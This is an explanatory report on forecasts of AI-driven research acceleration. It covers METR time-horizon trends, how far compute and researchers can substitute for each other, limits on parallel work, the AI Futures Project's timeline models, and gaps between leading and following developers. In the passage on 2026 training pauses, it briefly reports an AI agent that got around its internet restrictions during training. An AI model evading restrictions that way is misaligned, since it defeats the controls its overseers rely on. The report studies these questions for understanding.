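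Another of METR's results fits this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4 since October 2025, rather than 1.9, as we would expect if OpenAI had already sped up by then. METR offers two other possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

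Model size may also explain part of the acceleration. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump could have happened because Mythos is a larger kind of model than its predecessors. If so, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than METR's main estimate, though still substantial.

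Despite these explanations, the METR staff's judgement that AI is the main cause deserves some weight, because they saw internal evidence that outsiders can't see and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration. But METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

The explanations predict different trends for the coming year. If training for reasoning caused the doubling, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's work on research caused most of it, the rate should rise further as the models improve, unless the remaining problems become harder just as quickly. METR's staff were told that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, but they saw signs that it will soon do more on its own.

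Anthropic could test the feedback more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. For example, a company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress over several months. In November, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, ETV Bharat reports. That analysis would help most if it included the company's spending on running AI for research, which outsiders cannot currently estimate.

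## Whether research can speed up without more computing power

AI companies keep adding chips, so Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't show how fast its research would go with a fixed number of chips. The software-only view is right only if adding AI researchers can make up for not adding computing power for experiments, and if huge numbers of those researchers can work usefully at once.

### A hundred times as many researchers

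Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If labour and computing power count equally, the usual formula is:

**research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Suppose AI does a hundred times as much research work as a company's staff used to do, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The table shows the new total research effort as a multiple of the old level. When σ is exactly 1, effort is the square root of the product of compute and labour.

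| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.7 (Erdil and Barnett's figure from manufacturing) | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.98 | Almost 2 | 2 |

The elasticity, σ, also affects how high the return to research, r, has to be for progress to accelerate. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and labour makes up about a third of research input, as Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r has to exceed 3. Their figures for OpenAI imply an r just below 1.

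Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if each advance makes the next one easier. They find that condition implausible because it would let a fixed team of human researchers cause an intelligence explosion without any help from AI.

### What AI companies bought as prices changed

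Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from companies' spending. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace people with computing power will buy much more of it per employee. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from financial statements and estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used chip rental prices as the price of computing power and counted all staff, including people who don't do research.

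The estimate of σ depends on the measure of compute. Using raw computing power gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy to substitute. Using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of a leading model gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

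The estimates differ because leading models grew so quickly. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the leading model needs a hundred times as much of it. An experiment near the size of that model now costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on staff. If research depends on raw computing power, they were replacing people with something that had become cheaper. But if it depends on large experiments, they were spending more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that people couldn't replace those experiments.

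Whitfill and Wu have better data for the estimate based on raw computing power. But adding the size of training runs to that calculation changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if that version is right. The other estimate relies on a report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company and year, so in their data the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 per cent of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but the results could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

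Even the estimate based on raw computing power falls below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. A value below 1 would put a ceiling on research effort, although with the equal weights used above, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting level. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's nine-author paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

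Computing power may also determine how much a new algorithm helps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.9 when used together. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

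Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. An LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to Transformers and another 3.7-fold gain to the discovery that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. These two changes account for more than ten of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency that they can explain. For a small training run, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that the researchers would expect from better chips.

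This affects estimates of r, because part of what looks like research progress may come from using the same algorithms on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that increasingly large models of the same design can appear to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from that study, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.83 at the higher rate and 0.37 at the lower.

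However, a leading company that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number. It would lose the gains that come automatically from making models larger, but a new algorithm that works best at today's scale could bring its full benefit immediately. The evidence is also limited, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, and they extrapolated a long way from there to the leading models of 2023. Better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, and the study doesn't cover later methods for training models to reason.

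Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large models, but suggest that developers may have found such algorithms precisely because they were adding chips. They illustrate the pessimistic case with an equation in which algorithmic efficiency, *A*, helps only until it equals training compute, *T*:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further doesn't increase capability until the company gets more chips. But developers with plenty of chips have little reason to look for algorithms that work well with few. If AI had to improve itself with a fixed number of chips, it might concentrate on finding better ways to use small training runs, as some university researchers already do.

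This is a reasonable reply, but nobody knows how many such algorithms there are. Between 2012 and 2023, university researchers had good reason to look for them because they had few chips, yet the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were modest. Useful algorithms may also be hard to recognise in small tests. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed a lot of computing power to develop and confirm, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

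The pace of algorithmic progress also determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this efficiency separately from the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for a software explosion. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, just above the required value of 1. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations overall, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth to 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, and including them would lower these odds.

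### When too many researchers work at once

Huge numbers of AI researchers might be hard to use even if chips were plentiful. In the usual growth equations, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. For example, if quadrupling the number of researchers always doubled the pace, a million times as many would make a year's progress in less than nine hours, which is too little time to train a leading model.

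In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that people or AI systems can usefully do only a limited amount of research in parallel at any moment. Each training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but finishing each run sooner requires technical advances such as faster chips. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Better tools can raise the limit, but developing them also takes research.

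AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to raise the limit considerably, at least once. But like Lambert, he sees a drawback in copies that think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

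If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of AI research, it doesn't delay the explosion. If it rises more slowly, it could either delay the explosion or leave progress growing at a higher but constant rate. Trammell doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question.

The delay is sensitive to how fast the limit rises. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency took 23 months. If the limit holds research back from the start and rises by only 0.9 doublings each time efficiency doubles, r falls to 1.08 and the ten doublings take about 32 months. If the limit rises by only 0.8 doublings, r falls to 0.96 and they take about 45 months, with progress slowing throughout.

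METR's July 2026 test with NanoGPT offers some early evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Returns from human work diminished much more slowly, at an estimated 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and their costs combine running the AI with testing its ideas, so the test can't show whether the agents ran out of ideas or needed more experiments.

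### Getting more from the same chips

If σ were 0.7, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could improve software only about five times as fast as today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls any ceiling below tenfold implausible and even a 30-fold ceiling doubtful. It gives 0.83 to 1 as the most likely range for σ. Within that range, the exact value would make little difference early in a software explosion. A hundred times the labour would raise research effort sixfold at 0.83 and tenfold at 1, while 100,000 times the labour would raise it 20-fold at 0.83 and about 300-fold at 1.

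Forethought gives several reasons to distrust figures from manufacturing. The studies behind them usually cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to equipment, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also account for additional workers but not for more capable ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that if every employee at an AI company were as good as its best, progress would be six times as fast as if everyone were average. The sample is small, but such a large effect would be surprising in a washing machine factory.

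There are also more ways to save computing power in AI research than to save equipment in a factory. Besides the smaller and better-planned experiments that Eth and Davidson describe, AI could improve the software that runs on the chips, build better tools around existing models, or use those models to produce training data. Research could speed up without more computing power even if only one of these approaches worked well.

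Eth and Davidson argue that better software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, because these would still take up the same share of the company's chips. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell considerably. The results from Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply, because growing training runs may have kept measured progress going even if researchers were making fewer discoveries.

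Despite these obstacles, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. It gives even odds to a much smaller acceleration.

### Experiments that could separate the views

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from past data, and propose experiments instead. In one, a company would randomly assign its researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improved algorithms. If labour and computing power count equally, as in the formula above, a team with a hundredth of the usual computing power would manage 30 per cent of its normal research effort if σ were 2, but only 2 per cent if σ were 0.5. A result near 30 per cent would support the software-only view, while one near 2 per cent would suggest that lasting acceleration requires more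 chips.

The differences in budget would have to be large, because doubling a team's labour would raise research effort by 46 per cent if σ were 2 and by 33 per cent if it were 0.5, which would be hard to tell apart in a small experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but it has the same problem. For the experiment, they suggest replacing some human researchers with AI agents, which would make very large differences in labour more affordable.

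Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power would matter less. Gundlach and colleagues have run tests of this kind. They found that the improvements to Transformers since 2017 helped small and larger models about equally, but the switch to Transformers, which brought the largest gain, helped larger models more. Repeating such tests on the largest models would take as much computing power as training them, so only a few companies could do it.

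Another experiment would measure how much progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill say a software explosion would look less likely if data accounted for most of the progress. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could help create some of the data for later training, so a software explosion might still be possible even then.

Trammell suggests measuring the limits of parallel work by giving the NanoGPT problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. If progress stopped increasing with group size even when the agents had plenty of chips, that would support the view that the speed-up will fade. If better coordination tools kept raising the useful size of the group, parallel work would be less of an obstacle. METR's test measured the effect of spending more on agents, so it covers only part of this question.

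In 2025, Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to provide evidence from an experiment that randomly varied both labour and computing power, though they warned it would be expensive.

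## How the assumed feedback moves forecast dates

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion include both the date when AI takes over AI research and the time from then until AI far surpasses people, and people often confuse the two. The strength of the feedback affects the length of that later period much more than the date. Until AI does most of the research, it can only partly speed up progress toward that point, so the date also depends heavily on how fast companies add chips and how capable AI must be to take over the research.

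The date when AI takes over coding and the date when it surpasses top experts in every field can move in opposite directions. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one reader expected the first sooner than the forecaster Eli Lifland did, but the second later. Some models cover only one of the two dates. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts after AI has taken over research, so it gives no date for that step.

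### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both quantities. Its main milestones are:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so it can do all AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.
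- A superintelligence is further above the best people than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task the forecaster thinks such a system would have to handle. This extrapolation determines how much effective compute the system needs, and the model then simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that level. As AI takes over more coding, the company can run its experiments sooner, its algorithms improve faster, and AI takes over still more coding. This feedback weakens as ideas become harder to find and experiments have to wait for computing power. Once AI does all the coding, most further acceleration comes from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments.

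The group's earlier model, which it used for AI 2027, had much stronger feedback before full automation. It assumed that if AI doubled research productivity, the pace of software progress would double permanently, even as ideas became harder to find. A programming error also exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. With median settings, the old model predicted that a superhuman coder, which is somewhat stronger than the automated coder, would arrive in January 2027, while the new model predicted December 2031.

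| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker feedback before AI takes over coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Weaker feedback therefore explains about two of the five years. The limit on experiments could also count as part of the feedback, because it reduces how much automated coders can contribute. Feedback would then explain about three years.

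After automation, the feedback has a larger effect. In the model's median case, better research taste alone can't sustain acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 per cent they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 22 months in the median case and 8 months at the AI 2027 rate. The full model is faster than this because it also includes new chips.

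With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and growth in the wider economy. He thinks feedback from these sources matters most when software improvements alone can't sustain the acceleration, since it could still lead to superintelligence within three years.

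### Assumptions that outweigh the feedback

Changing one parameter in the AI Futures model can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier, because AI that could outperform people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Doublings could get easier even if people did all the research.

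Small changes in how long each doubling takes add up. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings of the time horizon. At four months each, they would take 28 months. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, they would take 21 months. If each took 10 per cent more, they would take 38 months. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, calculated that assuming equally hard doublings would move his forecast date for an automated coder back five years, to 2034. But if the horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date would be 2030 under the same assumption.

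Kwa built a simpler model that doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters instead of 33. With *S* for algorithmic efficiency, *L* for the number of human researchers, *C* for computing power and *f* for the share of research tasks that AI can do, it reads:

**yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

In this model, people do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. AI never reaches 100 per cent, but in the median simulation it reaches 99 per cent in 2032.

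The feedback in this model is fairly weak. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies research output by only about 2.6. The growth in computing power that he assumes for the next few years would increase output by as much in a year and a half. A rough calculation with these values suggests that keeping AI's help at its January 2026 level would delay 99 per cent automation by less than a year. The date depends more on β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, and on how quickly AI takes over more tasks as it improves.

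Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This is a strong conclusion from a model that took him about 15 hours and relies on what he calls educated guesses. He also leaves out research taste, so his model is of little use for estimating how fast AI would improve after automation.

### The latest dates for an automated coder

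In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because METR's time horizon had grown faster than they expected, which led them to shorten its estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to complete year-long tasks, rather than three-year tasks, 80 per cent of the time. These reasons had little to do with how strong the feedback is.

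In August, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating them, one based on AI company revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest uplift method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. The table shows how other inputs change the result.

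| Current uplift | Doubling time of the part above 1 | Uplift needed | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (median in the full model) | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (based on Anthropic's staff surveys) | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 (reported by Anthropic's staff in spring) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

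The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October would bring the date forward to early 2027, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence. A reader of the August update made the more basic objection that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work alone. If AI did 95 per cent of a programmer's work almost instantly, the programmer would be 20 times as fast, but a company that laid off its programmers might finish nothing.

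Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is limited evidence for those dates, because he chose the inputs for each method and the rest of the model is the same. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. It also found that AI was progressing about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

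The update's third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He thought the model's figures of 70 and almost 90 per cent were too confident. A reader commenting on the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for a top-expert-dominating AI less than two and a half years away, so before early 2029. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions were not getting closer together, although they use the same model.

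In November, Way Into AI attributed to the group a 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. That may be the most likely year in the group's forecast, and the median can be much later when a forecast allows for very late dates.

### If companies add chips more slowly

All these dates rely on AI companies getting much more computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what happens if they don't. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute alone, which rules out a software-only explosion. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that they will slow down together:

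**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)**

If the time horizon doubles every seven months and compute growth falls by half, the horizon will double every 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them with 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. This delay is longer because the 80 per cent milestone would still be further away when growth slowed.

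As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, but two families aren't much evidence.

Events since 2025 have weakened the forecast. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, and that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Month-long tasks are less than four doublings from 16 hours. If the recent pace continues, AI could complete half of them by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown could still delay AI that is more reliable or can handle longer tasks.

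In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of AI time horizons somewhat. But it also expected AI to do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for AI that can do month-long tasks.

Longer building times could also slow growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time needed to install the chips. If OpenAI's stock of computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Growth in the largest training runs might slow less, because a company can use a larger share of its chips for training.

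Money may also run out. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a trillion dollars' worth of computing power in 2030 would become about 50 trillion dollars' worth in 2035, close to half of what the world now produces in a year. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) puts the cost of training a leading model at 1,000 dollars in 2017 and nearly 200 million dollars in 2024. In a version of the paper published in World Commerce Review, *The tension between AI and productivity*, he warns that continued exponential growth would make AI investment "totally unaffordable within a decade".

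Amodei, by contrast, expects the industry to spend trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029, as Wachter notes in a paper on AI investment and growth. Cunningham and colleagues also list electricity, capital and economic growth among the possible limits on computing power. A shortage of money would matter most if the economic loop were weak and software progress depended on new chips.

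### Forecasts of different events

Other forecasts appear to disagree partly because they predict different things. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This would require effective compute to grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

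When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable in time. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, perhaps partly because the two-year period would have to start by the beginning of 2027. An acceleration that began in 2028 would count only if it were extreme. The sample was small, and the participants answered before the advances of 2026.

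OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which it repeated in a September 2026 post on research acceleration. That month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it says tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

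The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey of its expert panel used a much more demanding milestone. AI would have to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
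| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can automate research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor without human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
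| METR's 2025 survey | Threefold acceleration in effective compute over two years | Before 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Kwa | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Median of 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it happens before 2100: experts' median 2050, superforecasters' 2047 |

A person could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AI that surpasses most professionals in every office job in 2050, but only if they also expected a slow take-off or very narrow progress. A rapid and broad software explosion would put the two dates much closer together.

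### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecast dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The group thinks a forecast of what is possible is more informative than a guess about what governments and companies will do.

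The dates are therefore earlier than the same people should actually expect. Halstead's 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 would fall to 42 per cent if there were a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. The chance would fall further if alarming advances made a slowdown more likely, because slowdowns would then tend to happen when AI was on course to arrive early.

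AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI said it paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. The Press Trust of India reported another pause at OpenAI in September, after an AI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Amodei then called on the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, according to the news agency ANI. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

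These pauses show that development won't always go as fast as it could, but they were too limited to change the forecasts much. A complete three-month halt across the industry would delay later milestones by about three months. A pause in some training at one company would cause a shorter delay, because its researchers could keep working on algorithms and its rivals could keep training.

A lasting speed limit could have a much larger effect, but only if the feedback is strong. In the earlier example, ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 23 months if r is 1.2. If a rule prevented any doubling from taking less than four months, the ten doublings would take 40 months. If r is 0.8, the same rule would change nothing, because no doubling takes less than four months.

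The AI Futures Project recommends such a limit in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so AI would keep improving at closer to its historical pace. The ten-year delay is twice the five years by which the group's new model moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder.

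## When a developer's lead grows and when it closes

A follower that stays six months behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability if both speed up. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, the leader has about 3.2 times the effective compute of a follower six months behind. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year for both, the leader would have ten times as much. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap would grow from about 7.5 points to 15.

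The table shows how many times as much effective compute the leader has at different speeds and lags.

| Growth in effective compute | Three months behind | Six months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100-fold a year | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000-fold a year | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

A follower can shorten the time by which it trails the leader and still fall further behind in capability. If its lag fell from six months to four while progress sped up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, the leader's capability advantage would grow from 3.2-fold to 4.6-fold.

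Whether a fixed lag matters more or less over time depends on r, the return to research. In the earlier example, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes four months once AI does all the research. Suppose a follower goes through the same doublings six months after the leader. If r is 1.2, the leader's algorithms are about 3 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and about 18 times as efficient when the leader completes its tenth doubling. If r is 0.8, the gap shrinks from 2.7-fold to 1.3-fold over the ten doublings, although the follower is still six months behind.

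### Three gaps and the forces that close them

In these examples, the follower makes the same progress as the leader, only later. But a lead can also help the leader progress faster, so that the gap grows in months as well as in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models when this happens between two blocs of countries. Much of the reasoning also applies to companies, though rival companies can often buy chips from the same suppliers.

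Technological leads have usually faded. In a shorter essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, which both eroded as rivals copied the technology and further improvements became harder to find. But Sytsma also points out that a follower could match the leader's best AI models and still use AI less widely or have far fewer chips to run it on.

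The model therefore follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- The technology gap is the difference in how productive their technology is.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity they have for running AI.

Sytsma measures each gap as a natural logarithm, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. At the start, the leader gets a temporary boost to all three gaps. Once the boost has faded, and while there is enough hardware, the gaps change as follows:

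**yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap**

**yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap**

**yearly change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap**

The income gap combines the technology and deployment gaps with the difference in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values in the simulations |
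|---|---|---|
| λx | How quickly the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How quickly the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a lead in deployment adds to the lead in technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology adds to the lead in deployment | 0 to 1 |
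| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The three λ (lambda) values describe how each gap changes on its own. The technology gap closes as knowledge spreads, and the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI and the leader runs out of new uses for it. The hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own data centres and finds other suppliers. A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years.

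Hardware can also limit deployment. If the leader wants to use more AI than its chips can run, its deployment lead grows more slowly, and the leader learns only from the AI it does run.

### How a lead can feed itself

When λx > 0, technology is **self-reinforcing**. The leader's better AI speeds up its research by more than the follower can make up through copying and catching up. The technology gap doubles about every seven years if λx is 0.1, and about every 1.4 years if it is 0.5. Because the gap is the logarithm of the lead, one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, and a second turns that into a 16-fold lead.

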